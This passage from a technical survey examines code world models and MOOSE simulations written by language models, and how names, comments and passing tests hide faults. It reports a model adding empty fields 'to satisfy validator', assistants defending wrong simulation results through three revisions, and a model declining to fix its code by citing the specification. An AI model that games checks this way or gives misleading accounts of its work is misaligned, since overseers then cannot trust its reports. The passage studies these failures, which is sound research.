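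The system calls a solver "verified" once it has passed every test written so far. Someone who read a program that called a verified contact solver, with the center of mass among the inputs, would have good reason to think that the rotation was right. Of the other two models, gpt-oss-120b passed eight of the nine tests, failing only the one for the center of mass, and Qwen3-Coder passed at most three.

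### Correct code with the wrong names

In the program that solved Reacher, the comments are right and some of the names are wrong. Qwen3.5 headed it "forward kinematics" and explained that the joint angles determine the position of the fingertip. But the angles are stored as `arm.x` and `arm.y`, which look like the coordinates of the arm. With an offset for the base left out and the notation shortened, the central lines are:

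```python
j0 = new_state["arm.x"]
j1 = new_state["arm.y"]
finger_x = link1_len * cos(j0) + link2_len * cos(j0 + j1)
finger_y = link1_len * sin(j0) + link2_len * sin(j0 + j1)
```

The cosines show that the two numbers are angles, since the cosine of a position has no meaning here. Adding an x coordinate to a y coordinate would make no sense either, but if `j1` is the bend at the elbow, `j0 + j1` is the direction of the second link.

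Bai and Xiong print a scene description that gives the arm's x as −2.765 and its y as 0.973. If these were positions in meters, the arm would be far from its own fingertip, even though it can reach only 0.24 m. If they are angles, and each link is 0.12 m long, the fingertip is at (−0.138, −0.161), which matches the scene description. The software had worked out the angles from a picture of the arm, so the match illustrates the formula but does not test it.

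The fit gives better evidence of what the constants represent. The program started with both link lengths at 1.0 m, and the optimizer brought them to within 3% of the true value of 0.12 m. Unlike the negative friction, these constants represent the quantities they are named after.

Qwen3.5 had to use the name `arm.x` because all four tasks shared a data format that puts an object's numbers into fields such as `x`, `y` and `angle`. The prompt included a warning that these were "generic slots" whose meaning the model had to infer, and Qwen3.5 inferred it correctly. A person who reads the program without having seen the prompt gets no such warning.

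Even this program has an omission that its header doesn't reveal. Three runs with Qwen3.5 all found the forward kinematics, but the share of episodes they solved ranged from 83.6% to 98.4%. Two of the resulting programs had almost identical laws and constants, and "forward kinematics" describes both equally well, but only one stopped the elbow near its physical limit of 2.79 radians. Adding the limit to the other program raised its score to match the simulator's.

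Action names in Atari games can be similarly misleading. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders and platforms, the `FIRE` action makes the character jump. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines the predictions of hundreds of small functions written by GPT-4o, each for a single rule of a game. One function for Montezuma's Revenge sets the player's vertical velocity to −6, which is upward on the screen, when the action is `FIRE` and the player is standing on a platform. Another, for `RIGHTFIRE`, sets the velocity to −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9 in turn, so the player rises and then falls.

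The name `FIRE` comes from the game controller, but GPT-4o's functions still describe the action's effect correctly. A program that WorldCoder wrote for the same game included an ability to fire bullets, which the game doesn't have, and let the player fly around the map. The action's name may have suggested the bullets, though Piriyakulkij and colleagues don't consider this. They point out that WorldCoder writes one large program and can't give less weight to its faulty parts.

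Some of the misleading names in PoE-World come from helper code that the researchers wrote. When a function assigns a value to `center_x` or `left_side`, it appears to move the object there, but the assignment changes the object's velocity.

### Comments that hold only for one function

PoE-World also shows that a comment can describe its function accurately and still mislead readers about the whole program. The system learned a set of constraints to rule out impossible scenes in Montezuma's Revenge. The comment on one constraint is "Player's body must align with the center of the rope", and the code checks for that. But the program accepts a scene if any one of its constraints holds, so a scene with the player hanging beside the rope can pass by satisfying a different constraint, such as one about feet and a conveyor belt.

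Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because requiring every constraint to hold would rule out scenes that occur in the game. For example, a character climbing down a ladder can overlap with the platform the ladder is attached to. The choice makes sense, but it makes the word "must" inaccurate, and the line of code that shows this is elsewhere.

The small functions for movement have the same problem. A weight outside each function determines how much it contributes to the prediction, so a reader can understand every line of the function without knowing whether it has much effect. The model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of such code.

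### Whole programs from text environments

Names and comments can be compared with code most directly when a paper prints complete programs. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints them for seven environments in which an agent reads and writes text, including a household, a shopping site and the word game Wordle. A language model wrote each program from recorded play and repaired it until its predictions stopped improving. *PatchWorld* warns that such a program "can look interpretable while still encoding wrong rules" and notes that it includes no user studies. It does not compare the comments with the code. The mismatches below come from reading the printed programs, not from running them.

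In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden five-letter word and learns from colors which letters are right. The program has a function named `_is_consistent_with_history`, and its docstring reads "Check if a feedback is consistent with the belief history". Every path through the printed function returns `True`, so it checks nothing, though a comment inside calls it "a simplified check". Elsewhere, the program calls this function on the remaining candidate words in turn and uses the first that passes, which is always the first one it tries. Someone reading only that part will believe from the function's name that the program tests the words against earlier clues.

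According to another comment in the program, the starting state contains "all possible 5-letter words". The set is empty at the start, and according to a second comment beside it, words will come from the game's messages. Without an added table of memorized answers, the system predicted the full row of five colors correctly for 7.5% of guesses. Its agent still won every game, as did an agent with no world model, because a language model proposes the guesses and makes the final choice.

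Several of the programs have fields named `hypotheses` and `frontier`. In BabyAI, a grid world with colored objects, the comments beside them are "Track hypotheses about hidden state" and "Track frontier of exploration". The printed code creates the fields and copies them from step to step, but never puts anything in them. According to a comment in the household program, AlfWorld, the fields are there "to satisfy validator". The validator is the software that checks each program, and missing support for hidden state is one of the errors it checks for. The language model evidently met this requirement by adding the names. A reader relying on the names and comments would conclude that the program keeps track of different possibilities for the hidden state.

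The BabyAI program also contains the comment "Movement doesn't change object positions in this environment". This is true of an object's position in the room, but the program stores how many steps ahead of the agent each object is, and that number has to change with every step forward. Likewise, the code for a left turn changes the agent's stored orientation but still records the objects that were ahead of the agent as ahead.

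In TextCraft, players make items from ingredients according to recipes. The program collects the recipes it reads and has a line that reports "Could not find a valid recipe". But when it predicts the result of a crafting action, it checks only whether the player has the ingredients named in the command, so it would let a player craft a diamond from one stick. The prediction code never sets the outcome that triggers the error message, so the line about invalid recipes has no effect on predictions. The agent reached 95.8% success with this program and 93.8% without a world model, so the fault did not show in the results.

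The program for the shopping site WebShop has a function that is supposed to generate the next screen from the program's current representation of the site. After any purchase, the generated screen includes the maximum score of 1.0, even if the product is not what the customer asked for. The language model that chooses among the agent's actions receives these predicted screens, but Bai and colleagues do not report whether the perfect score ever led it to buy the wrong product.

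AlfWorld's program has a similar function with a similar docstring, but its comments are more accurate. According to them, the function returns "a generic success message for now", and a full version would reconstruct the scene. A reader who got past the docstring would at least have known that the predictions were incomplete. When the agent goes to a shelf, the predicted text names the shelf but lists no objects on it. The agent succeeded in 6.0% of episodes with this program, compared with 17.5% with no world model.

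## Simulations that run but encode other equations than the ones requested

Many of the programs described so far ran without errors but simulated the wrong thing. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models write engineering simulations. The programs are input files for MOOSE, an open-source platform for simulating heat flow, stress, chemical reactions and flow through porous rock. These simulations compute how quantities like temperature vary over space and time. They have no agent choosing actions, so they are not environment code in the strict sense. They are still useful here because software can work out which equations a file encodes and compare them with the ones requested.

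The study examines incorrect programs and does not cover comments or what readers understood. But in one experiment the models wrote a specification before the code, which is similar to writing a docstring and then a function.

### Equations in an input file

A MOOSE input file consists of named blocks. *Input File Structure*, from the documentation of BlackBear, a program built on MOOSE, explains that a sub-block's label is arbitrary, while its `type` names a class in the C++ source code. The class determines what the block does. The most important classes are the kernels. MOOSE's *Kernels System* (2021) defines a kernel as "a piece of physics", meaning one or more terms of an equation. Comments start with `#` and can go almost anywhere, according to MOOSE's *Input File* tutorial.

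MOOSE adds up the contributions of all the kernels k and boundary conditions b and looks for a solution u that makes the total zero:

R(u; ψ) = Σₖ rₖ(u; ψ) + Σ_b r_b(u; ψ) = 0.

This must hold for every test function ψ, a weighting that picks out part of the simulated region. Since the total is a plain sum, anyone who knows which term each class adds can list the kernels in a file and write down the equation they encode without running the file.

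The following is a constructed example. A steel rod one meter long has a conductivity of 30 and an even heat source of 1,000 watts per cubic meter, and both ends stay at 0 °C. With the other blocks left out, the file reads:

```
[Kernels]
  [steel_conduction]
    type = Diffusion
    variable = T
  []
  [heater]
    type = HeatSource
    variable = T
    value = 1000
  []
[]
[Materials]
  [steel]
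    type = GenericConstantMaterial
    prop_names = 'thermal_conductivity'
    prop_values = '30'   # W/(m K)
  []
[]
```

The `Diffusion` class has no coefficient, which amounts to a conductivity of 1, and nothing in the file uses the 30. The temperature in the middle of the rod should be qL²/(8k) = 1000/(8 × 30), or about 4 °C, but the file gives 125 °C. With `type = HeatConduction`, the kernel would use the steel's conductivity and give the right answer. The label, the property name and the comment are all true of the steel, but they would lead most readers to expect the cooler rod. Without the heater, the mistake would not affect the result, because the temperature between two fixed ends is then a straight line whatever the conductivity.

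The meaning of a class name is fixed but not always obvious. `Reaction` adds λu to the sum, giving ∂u/∂t + λu = 0, so a positive λ uses up the substance. `MatReaction` adds a term with the opposite sign. Song and colleagues had to correct the signs of 38 reaction terms in 34 of their own reference files.

### Comparing equations without relying on labels

Their verifier compares a file with a specification, which they call a contract. A contract lists the terms of the equations with their coefficients, the boundary and initial conditions, and whether the problem changes over time. The verifier does not run the simulation or use a language model to judge the file.

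It starts by reconstructing the terms. For each kernel, it looks up the class in a table of 130 classes and records the kind of term, the variable whose equation the term belongs to, the coefficient, any other variables involved and the region where the term applies. It follows references to materials and functions to find numerical values. For the rod, it would record a diffusion term for `T` with a coefficient of 1. It lists anything it cannot identify as unknown.

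Next, it puts the equations in a standard form. It adds together constant linear terms of the same kind, drops those that cancel, and removes conditions that MOOSE would apply anyway, such as a starting value of zero. For problems that do not change over time, it ignores the starting values of the unknowns, since they are only the solver's first guess.

The verifier then has to match the variables, because the temperature may be `T` in one file and `temp` in another. It pairs variables that have the same name, and if one variable is left over in each file, it pairs those two. Otherwise it compares the kinds of terms that act on each variable and accepts a pairing only if it is unique. Two substances that obey identical equations could be matched either way, so the verifier leaves the checks on them unresolved.

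Finally, it pairs up the terms and conditions and marks each check satisfied, violated or unresolved. Two numbers agree if they differ by at most one part in a million. A missing or extra term is a violation, unless an object on the list of unknowns could account for it. Two formulas with different text are unresolved, because the verifier does no algebra. The overall score is

S = (total weight of satisfied checks) / (total weight of all checks),

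where a missing time derivative has a weight of 4 and a wrong number 0.7. A single violated check is enough to count the file as violating its specification, whatever its score.

Song and colleagues tested how much the verdict depends on wording by making 962 changes to the expert files that left the physics alone. They renamed a variable or a material in 298 of them and added a material that no kernel uses, like the unused 30 in the rod example, in another 220. The verdict stayed the same all 962 times. A direct comparison of object types and parameter values, which already ignored labels and order, flagged 742 of these harmless changes and accepted only the 220 that reordered blocks.

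They also made 1,313 changes that did alter the physics, such as doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier passed none of them. It flagged 1,286, nine ended as unresolved, and the other 18 left no equation to reconstruct. When the team solved a sample in MOOSE, all 77 harmless changes gave the same solution as before, and 75 of the 80 comparable harmful ones gave a different one.

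Some names still matter because the verifier pairs variables by name. It might flag a file that swapped the names of temperature and concentration, even if the equations were right. The renaming tests used only new names, so they don't cover this case. The table of classes also has to be correct. Both the expert file and the model's file go through it, so a wrong entry would affect both and could hide a real difference between them.

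### Files that run and files that are right

The benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests in ordinary engineering language, without MOOSE's own terms. One is to find how a substance spreads through a one-meter square over two seconds, given the diffusivity, the flux entering from the right and the conditions on the other sides. Each request has a reference file written by an expert. A model's file counted as runnable if MOOSE finished, began solving, or reported no error within two seconds.

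| Model | Wrote a specification first | Runnable files | At least one violation | Only unresolved checks | All checks satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 132 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | yes | 78 | 52 (67%) | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | yes | 110 | 73 (66%) | 8 | 29 |
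| GPT-6 Sol | yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

The models in the first three rows wrote each file in one attempt from the request alone. Of their 180 runnable files with a violation, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and 30 had wrong or missing terms. A file with a wrong coefficient or boundary condition can still look complete.

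To see whether the violations mattered, Song and colleagues solved the files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the expert solutions. Of the 63 comparable files with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was almost twice the size of the solution. Only six of the 48 files that satisfied every check were off by more than 1%. In the two worst of those six, the equations were right, but the grid was too coarse to capture a layer about 0.3 mm thick.

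One of the violating files gave the right answer by luck. It set a diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignored, but the substance was evenly spread in the solution, so the diffusivity made no difference. A person reading the file would have had good reason to think that MOOSE used the value. According to BlackBear's documentation, MOOSE normally reports an error when a parameter doesn't apply, but the execution check in this study allowed unused parameters.

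### A written specification and the code that follows it

For the last five rows of the table, the model first turned the request into a contract, then wrote the file with both in its prompt. Of GPT-6 Sol's 143 runnable files, 97 still violated the expert reference. The violation rate for GPT-5.4, the only model in both parts of the table, went from 59% to 57%. That comparison is rough because software corrected some parameter names and object types in the second set of files before testing. The OpenAI models also ran with reasoning switched off and might do better with it on.

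The model may misread the request and write a wrong specification, which the code may then follow faithfully. The specification can also be right while the code departs from it, in which case the specification is misleading in the same way as the docstring of `push`. Song and colleagues do not report how much of the 68% comes from each error, but their other results show that both occur.

The specifications themselves were often wrong. Those written by GPT-6 Sol scored 0.804 on average against the experts' specifications. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications, which had a median of two correctable mistakes per request.

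Code also departed from specifications. In one case, GPT-5.4 specified a diffusion coefficient of 30 for the temperature but then wrote a file that set it to 1. The study does not show that file, but a kernel without a coefficient, as in the rod example, would produce this mismatch.

Another experiment roughly estimates how much each error contributes for GPT-6 Sol. Its files scored 0.816 on average when the model reviewed them against its own specification and 0.886 when it had the expert specification, so part of the shortfall came from misreading the request. Adding a list of the remaining mismatches raised the score to 0.911, so even with the right specification, GPT-6 Sol had left in errors that it could fix. The gap between 0.911 and 1 is harder to interpret because it includes checks that the verifier could not resolve.

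The two errors also appear in general programming. In *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people judged the written reasoning behind 1,023 programs by three older models. Of the 813 programs that failed their tests, 757 had faulty reasoning and 56 had correct reasoning, so by this count a wrong plan was by far the more common cause. But the judges could see the test results, which may have made them quicker to fault the reasoning behind failed programs. The paper reports that 18.5% of programs with correct reasoning failed, although its own counts give 23% (56 of 241).

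*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept the plans the same and changed the model that wrote the code. With plans by GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved ranged from 26% for a small Gemma model to 73% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The small model must have failed to carry out many plans that were good enough for a stronger one. This fits the earlier finding that comments can act as plans for the code below them, but it also shows how much a plan leaves for the coding model to work out.

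In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), the researchers wrote a detailed docstring as the specification for each task. The 17 tasks came from the same kind of engineering simulation, such as the bending of a plate or the vibration of a structure. The best of 15 models wrote correct code in 74 of 85 single attempts (87.1%). If the other 11 functions kept their docstrings, each docstring accurately described a calculation that the function did not perform correctly. The failure rate was much lower than in MooseBench. The tasks and models differ, but a docstring that spells out the formulation also leaves less room for misreading.

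Text that a model writes after the code can repeat the code's faults. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models given a faulty program sometimes write a formal specification that matches the fault instead of the requirement. This happened less often than writing a specification that the program failed, but it is harder to notice because an automatic check then approves the faulty program.

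A language model's explanation of simulation results can also sound right when it is wrong. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a researcher with no training in the field used GPT and Claude to build a MOOSE simulation of graphene growing on copper. Both assistants used a transport term for a gas of constant density, although the density varied about fourfold. The simulation converged and showed methane running low, as it would if the reaction were using it up. A later version lacked the factor that slows growth as the copper surface fills up. This and other mistakes made the surface fill about 200 times too fast. Through three revisions, the assistant defended the results with plausible arguments about the speed of the reaction relative to the flow of gas. The researcher found the faults by checking the terms one by one against published equations.

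### Repairs toward a wrong specification

The verifier lists exactly where a file and a specification disagree, so a model can be given the list and asked to repair the file. Song and colleagues tested this with seven models. Each model repaired the same starting file three separate times, once after an instruction to review the file, once after seeing MOOSE's log, and once after seeing the verifier's list. The verifier used the specification that the model had written, because in practice a new request has no expert specification.

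Compared with the model's own review, the list raised the average score by 0.024 for GPT-6 Sol but lowered it by 0.037 for GPT-5.4 and 0.048 for GPT-6 Luna. With GPT-5.4 mini, 35 files scored lower after the repair. In 28 of them, the model removed a mismatch with its specification that the verifier had reported, but the repaired file had new violations of the expert reference. The same happened in 30 of the 54 files that GPT-5.4 made worse. When these two models reviewed the files themselves, it happened twice for one and never for the other.

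The models could have caught some of these mistakes, because the prompt still contained the original request. But the list labeled its entries "definite mismatches", with no indication that the specification might be wrong. Running the files would not have exposed the problem either. After repairs based on the list, 143 of GPT-5.4's files ran, compared with 138 after its own review, although their average score was lower.

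To check that the specifications were to blame, the team corrected them in steps and repeated the repairs from the same starting files. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Feedback | Own specification | One third corrected | Two thirds corrected | All correctable errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Own review | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4 | Verifier's list | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
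| GPT-5.4 mini | Own review | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Verifier's list | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.711 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Own review | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.780 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verifier's list | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.792 |

The list did worse than the models' own reviews at first, but better as the specifications improved. The same corrections helped the models' own reviews only slightly. Those reviews were worse at finding mismatches, so they left correct code alone when the specification was wrong but also left faulty code in place when the specification was right.

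A specification's average accuracy did not predict whether the list would help. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications but was still among the models that lost most. A few mistakes are enough to cause a loss if they contradict correct parts of the code. *BeSpec* (2026) makes the related point that, in programming generally, better planning and repair only help a model that has misread the request carry out the wrong reading. Document testing, which turns a docstring into tests for the code, carries the same risk when the docstring is wrong.

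### Languages with fixed parts

Even within MOOSE, the verifier does not check the grid, the solver's accuracy or the coordinate system. It would not catch an error like the one in Chiang and He's project, where GPT swapped two of the axes. MOOSE users can also write new kernel classes, which the verifier leaves unresolved until someone adds them to the table.

The method needs a language that represents the problem as a sum of separate parts, each with a known mathematical meaning, and a request that can be put in the same form. Song and colleagues judge that FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy, three other tools for solving such equations, meet these conditions. OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow, does not represent its equations in the required form.

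Most code world models are ordinary Python, where a function's body determines what it does, even if the function is called `diffuse`. A table that assigned a meaning to that name would repeat the assumption that misleads readers, which is that the name describes what the code does. The rules of a game also depend on conditions and the order of steps. `push` is wrong because it compares against the wrong cell, and no list of terms would reveal that. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike.

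Researchers usually test such code by checking what the simulation does. Shende and Camburn (2026), in *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation*, have a vision model judge eight frames of the finished animation. For *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 436 checks on the simulated objects, for example that a ball's first bounce reaches between 60% and 95% of the height it fell from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the older commercial models tested, passed 23.8% of the checks, with a crashed program counted as failing all of its checks. These checks don't depend on how the code is written, but they cover only the events an expert thought to test, and a failed check doesn't show which line is wrong.

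## Why faulty environment code passes its tests

An acceptance test checks the code's behavior independently of its names and comments, but only for the recorded transitions in its sample. For any other situation, the reader must trace the code or trust the names and comments. A score of 100% doesn't show which situations the sample covered.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, by Javier Aguilar Martín, measures what such a score can miss. Models from the GPT-5.4 family received the rules of a game and, in the main experiments, about 40 games between random players. They wrote and repaired Python programs much as Gemini did for Lehrach and colleagues, and a program passed once it reproduced every recorded move. The final test normally used the same games as the repair stage, so it contained nothing new. The study examines wrong programs and how well they play, not comments or readers,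 so any conclusion about misleading text is an inference.

### A rule that random players seldom reach

In three small games with complete rules, the programs that passed their tests also agreed with the real game in practically every state a planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked one accepted program in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. However, the function `legal_actions` gave the wrong answer in 880 finished positions because it didn't check whether the game was over. This fault can't affect a planner, which doesn't look for moves after a game ends, but a person who trusted the function's name would be wrong about those positions.

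A serious failure requires a rule that matters in good play but rarely comes up in random play. None of the five rules tried in Connect Four met both conditions. Those that strongly affected good play also decided between 12% and 38% of random games, so each would almost certainly come up in 40 random games.

A chess-like game on a five-by-five board worked better. Players try to capture each other's general, and the game is a draw if both generals survive 100 moves. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more material at the move limit. It decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%. The paper estimates that it decides about half of competent games. That is probably too high, since the planner reached the move limit in only 27.5% of 120 games in another of the paper's measurements, though this is still much more often than random players did.

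To isolate the effect of the missing tiebreak rule, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that was otherwise correct. The program agreed with the full game in at least 98% of the states its planner visited. In 2,400 games against a planner with the complete program, that planner scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the complete program. The difference is 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 11.7.

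Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tiebreak, and nine of them reached 100% transition accuracy. Those nine scored 0.154 less than the complete program under the same conditions, probably because they had other small faults. None of their samples contained a game decided by the tiebreak. In ten other runs the sample did contain one, and all ten programs failed the test. When the prompt included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and scored only 0.024 less than the complete program.

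The study has no clear example of a program whose text stated the tiebreak but whose code left it out. Such a program would be the counterpart of `push` and its docstring. The model seems to have implemented the tiebreak whenever the prompt stated it.

### The chance of missing a rule

Suppose a rule affects a random game with probability r. A single game then leaves the rule untouched with probability 1 − r. If the N games in the sample are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that no game involves the rule is

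P(miss) = (1 − r)^N.

For the tiebreak, r is 0.0253.

| Games in the sample | Chance that none involves the tiebreak |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 40 | 36% |
| 120 | 4.6% |
| 200 | 0.6% |

Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini five recorded games, and Dainese and colleagues used ten recorded episodes for most environments. A rule as rare as the tiebreak would usually not come up in samples that small. It takes 117 games to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

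Aguilar Martín calculates the expected harm by multiplying the chance that the sample misses a rule by the drop in win rate when the code lacks that rule. With 40 games, this is 0.358 × 0.091, or about 0.033 in win rate. The calculation leaves out rules that appear in the sample but that the model still fails to write.

Rerunning the same 40 games does not increase N. Drawing new games for each repair round does, but if the loop stops at the first perfect score, each round gives a faulty program another chance to pass by luck. In one experiment with 120 new games per round, six of 20 GPT-5.4-mini programs passed without implementing the tiebreak, because each eventually got a batch in which it never came up. A batch has a 4.6% chance of containing no tiebreak, so the chance of at least one such batch in seven is 1 − (1 − 0.046)^7, or about 28%, which is consistent with six of 20.

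The formula also applies to `push`, whose only fault is that it lets a box enter a wall. Suppose the agent starts at cell 0, with the box at 1 and the wall at 8, and each recorded episode has ten steps, each left or right with equal probability. The faulty push happens when the agent reaches cell 7, in 22 of the 1,024 possible episodes, or 2.1%. The probability that it occurs in none of forty recorded episodes is 42%. In that case `push` scores 100%, and a reader must rely on the docstring and the code to find out what happens at the wall.

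### Why planners run into the fault

If the agent's reward grows with the distance the box has moved to the right, a planner that uses `push` will step right every time and reach the faulty push on the seventh step. The program predicts that the box will move into the wall and the reward will rise slightly, but in the real corridor nothing moves. Because a planner searches for the highest predicted reward, it tends to choose actions whose reward the program overestimates.

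Competent play also leads to situations that random play rarely reaches. In the chess-like game without the tiebreak, random games lasted 32 moves on average and the planner's games lasted 52. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the planner's share stayed between 18% and 28%. Raising the limit therefore made the tiebreak much less likely to come up in the acceptance test, but it still came up regularly in the planner's games.

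*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* proves that a fault can't lower the expected score by more than the probability that the planner's search uses the faulty part of the program at least once in a game. If the planner runs twice with the same random numbers, once with the correct program and once with the faulty one, both games are identical unless the search queries a situation in which the programs differ. The search also simulates moves that are never played, so a fault can affect a game that never reaches the faulty situation.

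One remedy is to include the planner's own games in the test. To try this, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a small game called Beacon and a faulty program for it. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On each turn one of two moves is safe, depending on the player's type, and the other loses at once. The survivors then guess each other's type, which their moves have revealed. Two random players both survive about once in 65,536 games.

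The function `infer_states` is supposed to list the hidden situations that fit what a player has seen. In the faulty program, it does this until the final round, where it returns the opposite of the opponent's true type. The program passed 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, but the planner then lost all 1,200 games it played using that program. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game the planner had played on a correct program, the test found four mismatches and rejected the faulty program.

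Beacon is an extreme case, designed so that one good game is enough. The remedy also works only if someone has a correct program or can let the planner play in the real environment. A test based on one planner's games gives little evidence about the places a different planner would go.

### Functions that the test never calls

Testing every possible transition would still miss some faults. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 write a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the center square, even after someone has played there. The program needed a function named `observation`, which returns what a player can see. The prompt specified that the center was hidden in one condition, but in the other it requested `observation` without specifying what was hidden.

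| Prompt | Transition accuracy | `observation` correct | `infer_states` correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| States what is hidden | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| Leaves it out | 1.000 | 2% | 18% |

The transition test compares complete positions before and after a move, so it never calls `observation`, and a larger sample would not have changed the result. A reader who sees the 100% score could easily assume that it covers every function and expect `observation` to return what a player sees. The error began in the prompt, which gave the model no way of knowing which square to hide. A separate test of `observation` exposes the error immediately.

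A name in the prompt caused another fault in the same study. The prompt required the model to write `infer_states(observation, player)` and relate it to calls of the function `observation()`. Inside `infer_states`, however, `observation` refers to the argument, which is a list. Calling a list makes Python crash, which is easier to notice than a function returning the wrong view of the board. Aguilar Martín at first blamed the model for the crashes. Once the argument was renamed `obs` and the prompt included a warning about the clash, all three affected games ran without errors.

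### When the recordings contain the missing rule

In the chess-like game, the models didn't work out the tiebreak rule from the recordings, even when failed tests gave them the chance. In one attempt, neither the small nor the large GPT-5.4 model added the rule after 12 rounds of repair with 54 real transitions that showed it. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had never included the expected scores. After the messages were corrected, all 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak. Nine were otherwise correct and stopped at about 99.9%. A system that keeps its best program when the repair rounds run out, as WorldCoder does, could end up using such a program.

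In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet identified the positions that its program got wrong. It left the code unchanged on the grounds that calling them draws "already matched the specification". The written rules were incomplete, but the model followed them instead of the recorded games.

The models did better at some tasks with continuous movement. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) tested models on a cart that runs into a wall and a pendulum that hits a stop. The prompts mentioned neither obstacle. When the recordings included a collision, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. This is an exception to the earlier finding that models translate written rules but don't infer missing ones.

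When the obstacle was a disc or a square in the plane that froze the moving object, none of 156 attempts produced the right region, even though the recordings showed the object freezing. Most often the model wrote a cutoff along a single coordinate. The evidence was often sufficient, since a three-line least-squares fit that assumed a disc recovered its size in 12 of 20 basic samples. When the prompt gave the region's form and location, the model found the missing constant in all 20 runs, so it could fit a number but failed to work out what kind of region it was fitting.

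When the recordings contained no collision, the earlier result recurred in full. A program that omitted the wall passed its tests, but the planner using it drove the cart toward a large reward on the far side, and the cart stayed pinned against the wall in every episode. A model can't learn a rule from recordings that don't show it, although it may have learned it elsewhere or may guess it. But guessing can add false rules. Four GPT-5.x programs contained an invented stop that their recordings could not rule out, and three of them also passed a test on new recordings. A comment describing such a stop would match the code but misdescribe the environment.

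### Replaying past play

An agent that learns an unfamiliar game by playing it has no correct program to compare its model with, so it can only test the model against its own history. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* does this by replaying its recorded attempts. It also has a plan executor, which simulates a plan, makes the same moves in the real game, and stops at the first screen that differs from the prediction. This tests the model on the moves the planner chose, but it uses up real moves, and the agent could bypass it. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of 25 public games. Rodionov suspects that some failures came from committing too early to a wrong model and then refining it.

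In the July 2026 follow-up, Rodionov writes that passing a replay shows "consistency with observed transitions, not correctness for unobserved states". The replay check requires all 64 by 64 cells of the predicted screen to match the recorded one after each action, unless the attempt has ended, but it ignores animations in between. Another check tests whether the planner can still finish levels the agent has already completed. It runs the plan inside the program, so a pass means that the planner and the program are consistent with each other.

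The agent is also allowed to copy details of the screen that it can't explain, so a program can match the recordings without containing the rule behind them. Rodionov's software reports every such copy as a warning, and the prompt calls this copying "modeling debt". Readers can use the warnings to find these copies, which they couldn't do from a passing result alone.

Rodionov compared four versions of a simpler agent on the same 25 games to find out what the checks contribute. The first kept only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth also had to run the replay checks. The scores below, out of 100, combine levels completed with the number of actions used relative to people.

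| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with replay checks came first every time, but its lead over the simplified program ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points. It also received fixed interfaces and code templates, so the checks may not be the only reason it did better. It used roughly two to three times the computing resources of the description-only version. Each agent played each game only once, and scores on single games varied widely. In one game, the version with replay checks scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, while the description-only version scored 90.6.

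With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, an updated description-only agent completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0, compared with 98.8 with replay checks. The games were public before that model came out, so it may have seen them in training. The comparison still suggests that replay checks help somewhat but aren't necessary for success. It doesn't measure how often a program that passed the replay was wrong elsewhere.

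### Checks whose names promise too much

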